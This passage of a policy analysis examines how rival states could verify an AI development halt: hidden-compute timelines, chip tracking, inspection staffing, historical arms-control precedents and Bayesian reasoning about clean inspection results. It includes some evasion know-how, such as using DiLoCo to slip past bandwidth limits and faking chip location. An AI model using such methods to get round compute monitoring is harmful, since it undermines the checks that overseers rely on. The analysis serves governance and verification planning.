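Better algorithms would shorten this. Suppose algorithmic efficiency triples each year, so that the same result takes a third as much compute, and that the hidden run benefits from each improvement as soon as it appears. After *t* years, each chip does 3ᵗ times as much useful work as at the start. The run is finished when the useful work adds up to five years' worth at the starting rate:

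(3ᵀ − 1) ÷ ln 3 = 5

This gives 3ᵀ ≈ 6.5 and T ≈ 1.7 years, or about 20 months.

| Hidden share of the fleet | Time the run would take on the whole fleet | Yearly gain in efficiency | Time on the hidden chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 3 months | None | 60 months |
| 5% | 3 months | 3 times | 20 months |
| 5% | 3 months | 10 times | 13 months |
| 5% | 1 month | 3 times | 11 months |
| 5% | 9 days | 3 times | 5 months |
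| 5% | 9 days | 10 times | 4 months |
| 10% | 3 months | 3 times | 14 months |
| 1% | 3 months | 3 times | 37 months |

Some of the assumptions favor the cheater. The calculation assumes that chips scattered over many buildings work together as well as chips in one hall. It also assumes that the state can improve its training method mid-run, which often requires starting again. A state that could not change its method mid-run would do best to wait about 19 months for better algorithms and then train for 11, finishing after about 30 months. A halt that stopped most research would also slow the improvement of algorithms.

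Other assumptions strengthen the accuser's case. The hidden fleet might grow through smuggling or domestic production. The state might have finished most of the run before the halt and need only the last tenth. Or it might already have a model good enough to improve its own successors, which the row with tenfold gains is meant to represent. Progress would then depend on how many experiments the hidden chips could run, and with only 5 percent of the fleet, research would go much more slowly than before the halt.

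The size of the feared training run matters most. MIRI's draft treaty estimates that 1,000 H100-equivalents could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 12 days, and that training DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025 took about four times as many operations. A cluster of that size, too small for satellites to notice, could therefore repeat R1's training in under seven weeks. This shows how soon a hidden laboratory can train a model that once required a leading one, though such a model would not be close to those of late 2026.

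### Can a large project stay secret?

AI Frontiers argues that audits of the main chip suppliers would let the United States and China "confidently measure the number of chips that exist." Investigators could compare that number with what the visible projects declare, and check further with satellite images and electricity data. The argument is strongest for new chips. Koopmanschap and Barten consider building a secret factory for leading AI chips infeasible today, and a project that needed a million of them would have to get them from the handful of companies that control the supply.

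Counting is less reliable for chips already in circulation. Hundreds of thousands probably reached China despite rules designed to stop them, and nobody knows the number to within a factor of five. China holds Huawei's production records, and it would be the state under suspicion. AI Frontiers' comparison would work well if China were the accuser and trusted American sales data, or if the United States were the accuser and China disclosed the records of Huawei and its memory suppliers. China is unlikely to do either in the first days of a crisis.

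A secret project also doesn't need a large building. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for data centers partly because better methods of distributed training will let many sites work together on one training run. They warn that several clusters of about 5,000 chips each might carry out a large run this way, so inspectors may have to watch fairly small sites. And a chip inventory does little about experiments that need only a few chips.

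The claim therefore holds for a hidden project about as large as the accused's known fleet, but not for one with tens of thousands of chips. A project of that smaller size would need a long time to produce a frontier model, provided that the known fleet has stopped and the hidden one can't grow. The accused can help show that it can't grow by letting the verifier track all new chips, imported or made at home, into sealed storage from the first day. Investigators would then be looking for a fixed stock, which would slowly shrink as chips failed.

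## How quickly verification could begin

Tracking every new chip into sealed storage from the first day would require inspectors already at the factories and ports, with legal permission to be there. Published estimates of how soon verification could begin range from "almost immediately" to five years, mainly because they assume different standards of proof.

### Three estimates

MIRI gives the shortest estimate, writing that in-person inspections could begin "almost immediately with current technology" if states let the inspectors in. Scher and Thiergart, whose report MIRI is summarizing, are more cautious in their detailed ratings. They estimate up to a year for verifying chip counts, up to two years for joint monitoring of everything that enters or leaves a data center, and two to four years for chips that report their own location. The estimates are compatible if "immediately" refers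 to the first visits and the ratings describe a finished system.

Another plan is modeled on the Cuban missile crisis, in which a small group around President Kennedy made the main decisions in 13 days. Leaders would spend two to four weeks on emergency decisions, then make an interim deal that gave them about three months. They would watch only the few data centers that could support runaway self-improvement, using methods their governments already trust, such as satellites, spies, export records and inspectors. Both sides would accept crude and intrusive checks because the deal would be short, and would use the three months to develop better ones.

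Harack and colleagues, at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, give the longest estimate. They concluded in July 2025 that states could verify rules on AI work in data centers "within a few years" if they made a serious effort. They also looked at a type of agreement that fits this crisis more closely, in which states detect a computing emergency and respond to it together. They consider such an agreement unverifiable today and only "maybe" verifiable after five years of work.

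To be cautious, they assume that developers can spread training over many small sites with little loss, that better algorithms will quickly reduce the compute needed, that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that a treaty might have to govern even that work in detail. In a crisis, an accuser has to take the assumptions about small sites and better algorithms seriously, but a shutdown removes the need to verify secret work while it runs.

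| Estimate | Earliest start | What the accuser could establish | What would stay uncertain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MIRI | Almost immediately | That declared chips are present and stay where they are | What the chips compute if they keep running |
| Interim deal | After two to four weeks | That the largest known sites are probably not doing the feared work | Smaller sites, and anything well disguised |
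| Harack and colleagues | Within a few years | That running chips follow detailed rules, without exposing secrets | Undeclared sites, which still require intelligence work |

Estimates of when verification could begin can differ even for the same technique. A chip's response time to servers in known places shows roughly where the chip is. Avellar and Grunewald think exporters could use this at fairly low cost with security features that some chips already have. Scher and Thiergart allow two to four years because they expect a government to try to extract the chip's secret key and fake its location, which a smuggler might not be able to do.

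The Washington think tank IFP studied automated AI research in August 2026 and came to a similar view of what is possible now. It writes that governments wanting a reliable international agreement today would probably need large-scale inspections or data center shutdowns. These measures may be enough for an accuser deciding whether to attack this week.

### Time limits in existing agreements

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets any member demand a challenge inspection at any location in another member state. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the treaty, must give at least 12 hours' notice before its team arrives. Its executive council can stop the inspection within 12 hours of the request, but only by a three-quarters majority. Within 12 hours of the team's arrival, the inspected state must start recording the vehicles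 that leave the site. It can negotiate the terms of access, but must let the team in no later than 108 hours after the team arrives.

Inspectors could therefore gain access five days after the notice (12 + 108 hours). Nobody knows how well the procedure works under pressure, because no member requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which isn't in force partly because the United States and China haven't ratified it, allows more time. Its executive council would have 96 hours to approve an on-site inspection, which would need the votes of at least 30 of its 51 members, and the team would have to arrive within six days of the request. The treaty's preparatory organization rehearsed such an inspection in Jordan in 2014. The exercise took four years to prepare and used about 150 tonnes of equipment.

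The Vienna Document is an agreement on military openness among European, North American and Central Asian states. A state that asks to inspect an area under the agreement gets an answer within 24 hours, and its team can enter 36 hours after the request. The team is small and has only 48 hours in the area. A state can also demand an explanation of unusual military activity, which is due within 48 hours. Ukraine did so in February 2022, when Russian troops were massing near its border. Russia did not answer in time and invaded on 24 February.

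These deadlines depend on years of earlier work. Governments negotiated the chemical weapons treaty for more than a decade, then took four more years to bring it into force. The Vienna Document of 1990 developed from inspection rules that governments agreed in Stockholm in 1986. By the time a chemical weapons team gets its orders, member states have already accepted its inspectors by name, given them visas valid for at least two years and approved their equipment. AI inspectors have none of these approvals, so even if the accused and the accuser copied the 12-hour rule into an agreement tomorrow, the first team would have to wait for visas.

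### Syria in 2013 and 2014

Syria's chemical disarmament is the closest precedent for an offer made under threat of attack. A sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus, on 21 August 2013, and the United States threatened air strikes in response. On 14 September Washington and Moscow agreed in Geneva on a plan to remove Syria's chemical weapons, and Syria applied to join the Chemical Weapons Convention the same day. The OPCW and the UN Security Council approved the plan on 27 September. The first inspectors reached Damascus on 1 October, 17 days after the Geneva agreement.

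Although Syria was at war, inspectors had visited 21 of its 23 declared sites by the end of October 2013. By then Syria had also put its declared production equipment out of use. Removing the chemicals took much longer. The last of about 1,300 tonnes left the country on 23 June 2014, more than nine months after the Geneva agreement and months behind schedule.

Syria's declaration was also incomplete. Syria disclosed more facilities during 2014, including one for the poison ricin, and OPCW experts kept finding gaps for years. In April 2017 sarin killed scores of people in Khan Shaykhun, and investigators from the UN and the OPCW held the Syrian government responsible. After President Assad fell in December 2024, the OPCW said more than 100 other sites might have had links to the program.

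The deal still worked as a way out of the crisis, because it prevented the air strikes and removed most of the arsenal, even though nobody could show that all of it was gone. But the OPCW already had 16 years of experience, trained staff and an agreed list of banned chemicals. An AI agreement would begin without any of these, so getting the first inspectors in place within 17 days is optimistic unless the two sides prepare in advance.

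### Cuba in 1962

UN inspectors never entered Cuba to verify the removal of Soviet nuclear missiles in 1962. On 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles under UN supervision, but he had not consulted Fidel Castro, who refused any inspection on Cuban soil. The UN secretary-general, U Thant, spent 30 and 31 October in Havana without changing Castro's mind.

The United States and the Soviet Union improvised a way to verify the withdrawal of Soviet missiles from Cuba. American aircraft photographed Soviet troops dismantling the launch sites and loading the missiles onto ships. The ships carried the missiles on deck, and the crews pulled back the covers so that American ships and aircraft could count them. They counted 42, the number Moscow had given. The last of the missile ships sailed on 9 November, 12 days after Khrushchev promised to remove the missiles.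 Kennedy ended the naval blockade on 20 November, once Khrushchev had agreed to withdraw his bombers as well.

The aircraft missed almost 100 smaller nuclear warheads that were also on the island. The Soviet Union removed them that year anyway, but American officials learned about them only decades later.

An accuser could use similar methods on AI hardware. The accused could put its network switches or a share of its servers outdoors, where satellites could count them without inspectors having to enter a building. This wouldn't work for a model's weights. Third countries may also refuse inspectors, as Cuba did in 1962. If the accused rents chips in Malaysia, its promise to admit inspectors there is worth little until the Malaysian government and the data center's owner agree.

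### Inspectors, equipment and permission

Ansari describes physical inspection as labor-intensive, and a rough calculation shows that the labor needed depends heavily on the type of halt. Suppose the accused has 2 million H100-equivalents, about as many as China had at the end of 2025, in 40 data centers of 50,000 each. If the chips are off, a team of six needs three days to check the power feeds, fit seals and cameras, sample the inventory and travel to the next site. Ten teams, or 60 inspectors, could cover the 40 sites in 12 days.

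If the chips keep running, the accuser will want inspectors on site around the clock. Each permanent post takes about five people, allowing for shifts and leave. Four posts at each site (the gate, the chip hall, the power room and the network room) would take 20 inspectors, or 800 for all 40 sites. The US stock of 14.5 million chips would fill 290 sites of the same size and need 5,800 inspectors. Even if the chips were shut down, ten teams would need almost three months to visit all 290 sites.

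The first inspectors would have to be people who already hold security clearances, since a new top-level clearance in the United States usually takes months. The most likely candidates are arms control inspectors, national laboratory staff and technical intelligence officers, though the accused will object to the intelligence officers. Few of these people have run a large AI cluster, so each team would also need an engineer from industry. The accused would have to accept foreigners without clearing them, so inspections would need escorts, covered screens and an agreed list of names.

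Each team would also need at least two interpreters who can translate a job log as well as a conversation. A mistake over whether an engineer said a run had "stopped" or "finished" could restart the crisis. Meters, seals and cameras are easy to buy but harder to clear for use, because the accused will want to take some of them apart first.

Getting legal authority could delay inspectors more than getting equipment. Private companies own most American data centers, and other customers' data is often in the same buildings. Congress passed a special law in 1998 to let chemical weapons inspectors into American businesses, with a warrant required if the owner refuses. No such law exists for AI. The president could try to use emergency powers, but a company could challenge them in court. In the first few days, the United States would therefore depend on written consent from a handful of large companies.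 According to AI Frontiers, the government could quickly place inspectors in American laboratories after a political shock. Admitting Chinese inspectors would require a separate, harder decision. Beijing can give its companies orders more easily, but it would have to exempt the visits from China's secrecy laws.

### A timetable

The timetable assumes that on day zero the accused orders a halt, both leaders want the offer to work, and the companies consent. It also assumes that the two sides have made no special preparations.

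| Time | What could be running | Source or assumption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 72 hours | The largest known sites switched off, with satellites watching. Live video tours that the accuser directs. Perhaps a first team at one or two sites | Koopmanschap and Barten note that an operator can cut a site's power from a single point. Avellar and Grunewald rate video tours "relatively established". The team assumes visas on arrival |
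| Two weeks | Seals, meters and cameras at several of the largest sites. First sample counts and interviews | Syria, where the first inspectors took 17 days. Assumes that a few dozen cleared inspectors are available |
| Three months | All large declared sites visited, in a country with about 40. Company inventories compared with chip sales. A channel for whistleblowers. A few halls open for essential services | The staffing estimate above. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs ready to use |
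| One year | A full count of declared chips. Bandwidth limits on halls that serve customers. First re-running of sample jobs | Scher and Thiergart for the count. Clymer's estimate of a year's lead time for the other two |
| Three years | Joint monitoring of what enters and leaves the sites. Checks on what running chips compute, at many sites | Scher and Thiergart for the monitoring. Harack and colleagues for the checks, if "a few years" means three. Their ratings assume five |

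The 72-hour row is the least certain. Even the chemical weapons treaty, whose members agreed to the procedure long ago, allows up to five days between notice and access. In the first three days, the accuser would mostly have to rely on its own satellites and on what the accused chose to show it. The accused could easily stage a video, but it would be hard to fake both a live video call in which the accuser picks the server racks to be shown and the fading of the site's heat as seen by satellite.

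Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and install monitoring devices outside the chips in as little as several months. But Cankaya's research note *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* lists manufacturing enough equipment for dozens of data centers as an unresolved problem. The one-year row therefore relies on bandwidth limits, which need fewer new parts.

New security features inside the chips would come even later. Harack and colleagues expect several years to pass before redesigned chips make up a meaningful share of the total. An accused state could hardly keep its older chips switched off for that long, so the three-year system would have to work with chips not designed for inspection.

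### How far AI could move in the meantime

METR, a research organization that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of task a model can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. IFP cites a doubling time of roughly seven months for this measure. More recent estimates are shorter. The UK AI Security Institute put it at 4.2 months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), for tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time. Anthropic gave it as "roughly every four months" in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026).

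Suppose the best model on the day of the offer can handle tasks that take a person 16 hours. This is about the longest that METR's current tests can measure reliably, so any longer estimate is an extrapolation.

| Time after the offer | Task length if it doubles every four months | Task length if it doubles every seven months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two weeks | 17 hours | 17 hours |
| Three months | 27 hours | 22 hours |
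| One year | 128 hours, or about three working weeks | 52 hours |
| Three years | About 8,200 hours, or four working years | About 570 hours |

A two-week delay for diplomacy matters little under either assumption. Three years is far too long to wait for a verification system while the laboratories keep working, and in an intelligence explosion progress would be faster than in either column. This is the best argument for stopping the chips before the checks are ready. A halt nearly stops progress at the sealed sites, so the inspectors no longer have to keep up with it. Progress could continue at undeclared sites, in other countries and in the accuser's own laboratories, which gives the accused a reason to ask for a matching halt.

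The monitoring devices also have to withstand hackers who keep getting better. IFP estimates that AI cyber capabilities double about every five months. At that rate, a device designed at the start of a halt and installed a year later would face attackers more than five times as capable as any its designers could test against. AI may also help the defenders find flaws, but the accused needs to find only one that the accuser has missed.

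### What the pilots of 2026 have shown

In a small but useful test of bandwidth limits in July, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026, *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*) connected two servers with two Nvidia A100 chips each and measured the traffic between them. One training run averaged about 1 gigabyte per second. Text inference averaged about 10 kilobytes per second, 100,000 times less. Image generation came closer to the proposed limit of 1 megabyte per second, with peaks of about 700 kilobytes per second.

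They also tried to evade the limit with DiLoCo, a training method in which each server works alone and exchanges results only occasionally. DiLoCo cut the traffic from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. Even for this short run on a small model, sending 100 gigabytes would take almost 28 hours at the proposed limit. They conclude that the limit withstands basic attempts at evasion, though more efficient methods than DiLoCo already exist.

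In the test, loading a permitted model into the chips broke the limit, a problem inspectors would meet on the first day. A real system would need an exception for loading, which a cheater could try to exploit. The monitoring software also ran on the inspected party's own machines, so an accuser would want proof that nobody had altered its readings. Still, two people built the whole test system in a research mentoring program, so at least some of the missing prototypes take few people to build.

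Two companies are working with newer hardware. Amodo is building a pilot that copies the network traffic of a rack of Nvidia H200 chips and re-runs samples of the work, according to its paper *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a test site with H100 servers where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring. That team controls the test plan and publishes its failures as well as its successes, which makes the results more useful to a skeptical government than a company's own demonstration. None of these projects is close to the size of a working data center.

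### Which preparations would save the most time

IFP estimates that barely 50 people worldwide work on technical AI verification, and it calls that estimate optimistic. Some people in the field want them to start with satellite monitoring, chip records and inspection procedures, which leaders could use in the first weeks. They would leave the most elaborate devices for later, because an interim deal would bring in far more money and staff. Scher and Thiergart reply, in effect, that more money can't speed up every step. They list secure chip enclosures, trusted data centers and protection against the theft of model weights among the work that governments must start early.

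The first group is right that inspectors' access comes before devices. If inspectors can't get into the data centers in the first two weeks, the crisis may be over, for better or worse, before any device matters. The easiest way to save time is for the US and Chinese governments to draft a short inspection protocol before a crisis. It would name the inspectors, provide their visas, list their equipment and set out what they may see in a sealed hall. This could save several weeks, which is most of the time available. The US-China AI dialogue is an obvious place to draft it, and IFP recommends using the dialogue to prepare verification measures. Each government could also get its largest data center owners to consent to inspections in advance, or pass a law like the one for chemical weapons.

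A national register of chips would save the next largest amount of time, perhaps months. Each government could keep its own register private and hand it over only in a crisis. Intelligence agencies could compile part of such a register for the other side's chips. IFP wants American agencies to track foreign compute as they already track nuclear material, because they would have to do much of the verification in any deal made before verification technology is ready.

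Test equipment could save years, but only if the halt lasts long enough to need it. IFP proposes a consortium of government and industry, shared test clusters, and a contest in which teams sign mock agreements and win prizes for cheating undetected or catching a cheat. It estimates that an ideal test cluster might cost tens of millions of dollars. A shutdown that cost $1 billion a week in lost sales would cost that much in less than a day.

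Governments can also make their own sites easier to inspect by keeping AI data centers away from secret military equipment, as Harack and colleagues recommend. This can't be done in a crisis but costs little when a company is still choosing where to build. As a trial, Washington and Beijing could each open one ordinary commercial data center to the other's inspectors for two days. These visits would reveal few secrets, and the lawyers, interpreters and engineers would find gaps in their preparations.

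## Whether the accuser would believe the findings

Good preparation gets inspectors on site sooner, but the accuser will call off an attack only if its leaders believe the inspectors' findings. How much a clean report should reassure them depends on how strongly they suspected the accused beforehand and how easily a guilty state could have passed the inspection.

### What a clean result is worth

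Suppose the accuser puts the chance of a secret race at 40 percent. An innocent state would pass the inspection 95 percent of the time and otherwise look guilty because of something like a lost log or a faulty meter. A guilty state would pass half the time, because it might have hidden the work well or moved it elsewhere.

In 1,000 crises like this one, the accused would be guilty in 400 and pass the inspection in 200 of those. It would be innocent in the other 600 and pass in 570 of those. So 200 of the 770 clean results, or 26 percent, would come from guilty states. A clean result lowers the accuser's suspicion from 40 percent to 26 percent. That is still above the 20 percent at which it attacks in the simplest case, where an attack is sure to work and brings no retaliation.

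With a stronger inspection, which a guilty state would pass only one time in ten, 40 guilty states and 570 innocent ones would pass. The accuser's suspicion of a state that passed would fall to about 7 percent, and it would have no reason to attack. But if its suspicion had started at 80 percent, the same inspection would lower it only to about 30 percent, and the accuser would attack.

| Suspicion before the inspection | How often a guilty state would pass | Suspicion after a clean result | Attack at a 20% threshold? |
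| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | Half the time | 26% | Yes |
| 40% | One time in ten | 7% | No |
| 40% | Nine times in ten | 39% | Yes |
| 80% | Half the time | 68% | Yes |
| 80% | One time in ten | 30% | Yes |

A clean result multiplies the accuser's odds of guilt by a fixed number, the guilty state's chance of passing divided by the innocent state's. For the strong inspection this is 0.10 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.105. An accuser that thinks guilt is 40 percent likely has odds of 0.67, which fall to 0.07. An accuser at 80 percent has odds of 4, which fall to 0.42, and it remains above the threshold. The strong inspection brings any accuser that starts below about 70 percent under the threshold, while the weaker one works only for those that start below 32 percent.

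The more suspicious accuser may be reasonable, since it may have an intercepted message that the other lacks. In that case, the accused would benefit from finding out what the suspicion is based on. If the accuser became 80 percent confident because of heat from two data centers, a full explanation of those two sites may reassure it more than a general tour of forty.

A second inspection may add little, because a guilty state that passed the first one because its secret work is in an unknown building will probably pass again for the same reason. If its chance of passing again is 80 percent, the accuser's suspicion falls only from 30 percent to 26 percent. If the second inspection were as strong as the first and fully independent of it, an accuser whose suspicion was 80 percent before the first inspection would end at about 4 percent. The second inspection should therefore look for something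 different, for example by interviewing staff after the first team has checked the meters.

The least certain number is how often a guilty state would pass inspection. Nobody has measured this for AI, so the accuser has to make its own estimate. If it believes the accused could fool inspectors nine times in ten, a clean result lowers the probability it assigns to guilt only from 40 percent to 39. Even a sincere accuser can be almost impossible to reassure if it believes this.

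### When innocence isn't enough

So far the accuser loses nothing if an innocent rival carries on. Suppose instead that it also wants to hold its rival back and would lose 15 from honest competition. It still loses 20 if it attacks. If it waits, it now loses 100 if the accused is guilty and 15 if not, so it attacks whenever it thinks the chance of guilt is above about 6 percent (5 ÷ 85). The strong inspection leaves a 6.6 percent chance of guilt, so it would narrowly fail to prevent an attack. If the accuser would lose more than 20 from honest competition, it would attack even a rival that had proved its innocence beyond doubt.

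Fear can have a similar effect without any wish to hold the rival back. In his reply to Britain's Iraq war inquiry, on the Tony Blair Institute's website, Tony Blair recalls that after the September 2001 attacks he and the US administration feared that terrorists might acquire chemical, biological or even crude nuclear weapons. Leaders who expect a disaster on that scale will tolerate less doubt. If the accuser in the example expects to lose 500 instead of 100, its threshold falls to 4 percent, so even 7 percent is too high.

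This is the best argument for the view that no finding would satisfy the accuser. Someone who thinks runaway AI could end in permanent domination or human extinction has reason to demand near certainty, which no inspection can provide. But the accuser also has to count the harm from an attack, which could be far greater than 20 if the target is a nuclear-armed state. If it were 100, the threshold would return to 20 percent.

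Leaders may also distrust their own experts. The findings will reach them as a summary of chip-hours and matching codes that few of them can judge, and an official who favors an attack can cite any analyst who is unsure. Domestic politics makes restraint harder still, because a president who has warned the public that a rival is weeks from dominating the world will have trouble explaining a decision to trust that rival's records.

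An accuser can easily misread delay in the same way, by treating it as proof of guilt. Suppose a guilty state would miss an inspection deadline 80 percent of the time, and an innocent one 60 percent of the time because of visas, lawyers and reluctant companies. If the accuser put the chance of guilt at 40 percent beforehand, a missed deadline should raise it only to 47 percent.

### Kumchang-ni, 1998–99

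In 1998 American officials suspected that North Korea was building a secret nuclear site inside a mountain at Kumchang-ni. That would have broken the Agreed Framework, the 1994 deal that froze North Korea's plutonium program. According to the Federation of American Scientists' page *Kumchangni*, the excavation was big enough for a 200-megawatt reactor. A South Korean opposition lawmaker claimed the site would yield enough plutonium for eight to ten weapons a year.

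Quinones doubted the story in *North Korea's Underground Construction*. He had been the State Department's desk officer for North Korea and knew from his visits that the country put many kinds of facilities underground. He believed intelligence officials had leaked the suspicion to influence policy, and he urged Washington to demand an inspection before drawing conclusions.

North Korea first demanded $300 million for access. It dropped the demand in March 1999, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Says N. Korea Site Nuclear Free; Perry Visits Pyongyang*, and the United States agreed to a pilot project for growing potatoes. The United States was also sending large amounts of food aid, which it described as purely humanitarian.

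Fourteen Americans reached the site on 20 May. According to the State Department's account, printed in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999), they had a guided tour and then spent two days underground, going through the tunnels repeatedly at their own pace to measure and film them. They found mostly bare rock, no equipment, and no sign that the North Koreans were hiding any part of the complex. On 25 June the US government concluded that the site did not contain a reactor or a plant for extracting plutonium, and was not suited to either. It added that North Korea could still adapt the tunnels with substantial work.

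Skeptics replied that satellites had detected more vehicles and people at the site before the visit, so North Korea might have taken equipment away. James Rubin, the State Department's spokesman, answered that construction had not reached the stage at which equipment would arrive. This was a good answer because a state can remove machinery in two months but can hardly make a finished reactor hall look like a half-dug tunnel. The agreement also let the Americans return, and the State Department (2000) announced that when they did so in May 2000, they found the tunnels still empty and unfinished.

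The finding eased the dispute. The Clinton administration had called the inspection essential to preserving the Agreed Framework, and the finding helped it meet Congress's conditions for funding the deal. William Perry, the president's envoy, arrived in Pyongyang the day after the team left.

The improvement lasted less than four years. In October 2002 Washington accused North Korea of a secret uranium program, which a visit to one mountain could not have ruled out. In *An Update on North Korean Nuclear Developments*, Hecker told the Senate how a North Korean vice minister had explained to him what happened next. The minister said that American actions that November had led his government to decide that the Agreed Framework no longer served its interests, end international inspections and leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

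### Iraq, November 2002 to March 2003

Inspectors returned to Iraq on 27 November 2002, after an absence of almost four years. A UN resolution had just given Saddam Hussein a "final opportunity" to comply with disarmament obligations from the Gulf War. By the end of February, the UN commission UNMOVIC had made more than 550 inspections without notice at about 350 sites, according to the United Nations (2003). The inspectors found some empty chemical munitions and a type of missile that flew farther than the rules allowed, but no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons.

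Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, told the Security Council on 7 March that three months of intrusive inspections had produced no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons program. By then his agency had carried out 218 inspections at 141 sites.

The ministers at that meeting heard the same reports and drew opposite conclusions. US Secretary of State Colin Powell attributed Iraq's limited progress to the large military force nearby, and Britain's Jack Straw said inspections with no end date would not disarm Iraq. The French, Russian and Chinese ministers thought the inspections were working and wanted them to continue. Hans Blix, who led UNMOVIC, asked for more time. In *Oral introduction of the 12th quarterly report of UNMOVIC* (Blix, 2003), he said resolving the main remaining questions would take "not years, nor weeks, but months".

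Nine days later, US Vice President Dick Cheney said on television that Iraq had "reconstituted nuclear weapons" and that ElBaradei was wrong, according to the transcript in Media Matters' *NBC's O'Donnell allowed Cheney to mislead on CIA Iraq intelligence "breakdown"* (2006). The UN withdrew its inspectors on 18 March, and the war began the next day. The Los Angeles Times (2003) reported that Cheney conceded in September that his claim about nuclear weapons had been wrong.

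After the invasion, American investigators searched Iraq and found no attempt to rebuild the nuclear program after 1991, no biological stockpiles and no substantial chemical ones. US intelligence had been badly mistaken, and the presidential WMD Commission's *Case Study* traces part of the error to an earlier one. In November 1990, analysts judged that Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. After the Gulf War they discovered that it had been much closer, and they became determined not to let Iraq fool them again.

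The analysts' suspicion was reasonable at first, but it became a presumption. The commission found that they "shifted the burden of proof" and wanted evidence that Iraq did not have the weapons. When Iraq bought high-strength aluminum tubes, most US agencies decided they were for enriching uranium. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. Analysts treated the rocket explanation as a cover story, so they took evidence against their theory as further evidence of Iraqi deceit.

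British officials reasoned in a similar way. The Iraq Inquiry described an "ingrained belief" that Iraq had kept some chemical and biological capabilities and could hide its activities from UN inspectors. British intelligence and ministers never examined the possibility that Iraq had nothing left. An accuser that is 90 percent sure of a state's guilt, and thinks a guilty state would pass inspection 80 percent of the time, will still be 88 percent sure after a clean inspection.

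The WMD Commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgments, which suggests that leaders who had already chosen war were not solely to blame for all this. Even honest analysts can build a theory that nothing could disprove. But the commission examined the analysts' work, not the leaders' reasons for going to war. Cheney also argued that Saddam would resume his programs as soon as the world stopped watching. No inspection could have settled that, because it was a prediction about what he would do later.

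Iraq had made its own position worse. Its declaration of December 2002 was long but offered no new evidence on the open questions. By 7 March, only ten of the 38 people UNMOVIC had asked for private interviews had accepted its terms. It took Iraq until 12 February to supply a list of 83 people who had taken part in destroying its chemical weapons in 1991.

### Why one accuser was reassured

The Americans could answer their question about Kumchang-ni by looking, because a reactor needs a large space and inspectors could measure every tunnel. In Iraq, inspectors were searching a whole country for items that might fit in a truck, and they also wanted proof of what Iraqis had poured into the ground 12 years earlier. Checking a sealed data center is like inspecting Kumchang-ni, but checking a promise that no other chips exist anywhere is much more like the search in Iraq.

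The accusers also wanted different results. The Clinton administration was already defending its policy toward North Korea, and a clean result at Kumchang-ni rescued that policy, while one in Iraq threatened a policy for which the United States had moved an army to the region. An accuser who hopes for a clean result may accept it too easily, and Clinton's critics suspected his administration of doing so.

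How long the accuser could wait also mattered. The lawmaker who raised the alarm in Seoul expected the supposed reactor to start four to six years later, so Washington had time to inspect the site, wait a year and inspect it again. Blix needed months that the American and British governments would not give him. An accuser that fears an intelligence explosion would be in an even greater hurry, unless a halt had already stopped the chips.

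Who did the inspecting also mattered. The United States sent its own people into the tunnels at Kumchang-ni, whereas in Iraq it received the findings of international bodies whose judgment some of its leaders rejected. Two cases are too few to show which difference decided the outcome. Kumchang-ni was also an easier test, because the dispute was about saving an agreement and the United States doesn't appear to have been days from an attack.

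### What would make an offer convincing

North Korea's consent to a visit was weak evidence of innocence. Nautilus Institute's *The Kumchangni Inspection and Perry's Visit to North Korea* pointed out that Pyongyang would want a clean report whether it had recently removed the evidence or the site had always been innocent. The two months between the agreement and the visit left time for a cleanup.

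An immediate halt is better evidence, because a state playing for time would be reluctant to offer one. Suppose an innocent state would offer one 60 percent of the time and a guilty state 20 percent. The halt alone would lower an accuser's suspicion from 40 percent to 18 percent. An accuser who started at 80 percent would fall to 57 percent, and a clean result from the strong inspection would lower that to 12 percent. The two steps together could therefore persuade an accuser whom the inspection alone would not.

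This is optimistic, because the guilty states most willing to halt are those with a good hiding place, which are also the most likely to pass an inspection. If guilty states that halt would pass half the time, the accuser that started at 80 percent would end at 41 percent.

Letting the accuser choose the sites makes the inspection itself stronger. If the accused has 40 data centers, does secret work in two and chooses which ones to show, it will always pass. If the accuser picks ten at random, inspectors will miss both sites 56 percent of the time, assuming they recognize secret work when they see it. If the accuser picks 28, they will miss both only 8 percent of the time. These two cases roughly match the weak and strong inspections in the example. Good intelligence could reduce the number of visits needed. Blix said he would rather have twice as much high-quality information about where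 to look than twice as many inspectors.

Tips that turn out to be wrong should also count against the accuser's theory. In his February update, *Briefing of the Security Council*, Blix (2003) said that intelligence had led his team to one private home with documents on uranium enrichment, but in other cases to sites with no banned items. Some of those sites held ordinary munitions, which showed that Iraq was moving weapons around for other reasons. Before a visit, the accuser's agencies could write down what they expect to find and how much they would change their minds if it wasn't there. An agency that had predicted a secret cluster would then find it harder to claim that an empty warehouse proves the cluster was well hidden.

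Reciprocal access could improve the accuser's judgment, though it gives no direct evidence about the accused. If American inspectors can't explain 6 percent of the chip-hours at a Chinese laboratory, and Chinese inspectors can't explain 7 percent at an American one, both governments will know that ordinary laboratories have some unexplained use. Reciprocity could also let the accused's leaders accept inspection with less humiliation at home.

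Inspectors from third states are useful mainly for persuading everyone other than the accuser. Blix's staff of more than 250 people from 60 countries did not convince Washington. Their findings did help other governments argue against the war, and the United States and Britain invaded without a majority in the Security Council. A neutral report can therefore make an attack more politically damaging to the attacker, even if the accuser rejects the findings.

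The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* says that monitoring built into hardware is attractive where the parties can't find an auditor they all trust. But experts disagree about whether hardware could settle disputes between states. Estimates in the brief range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

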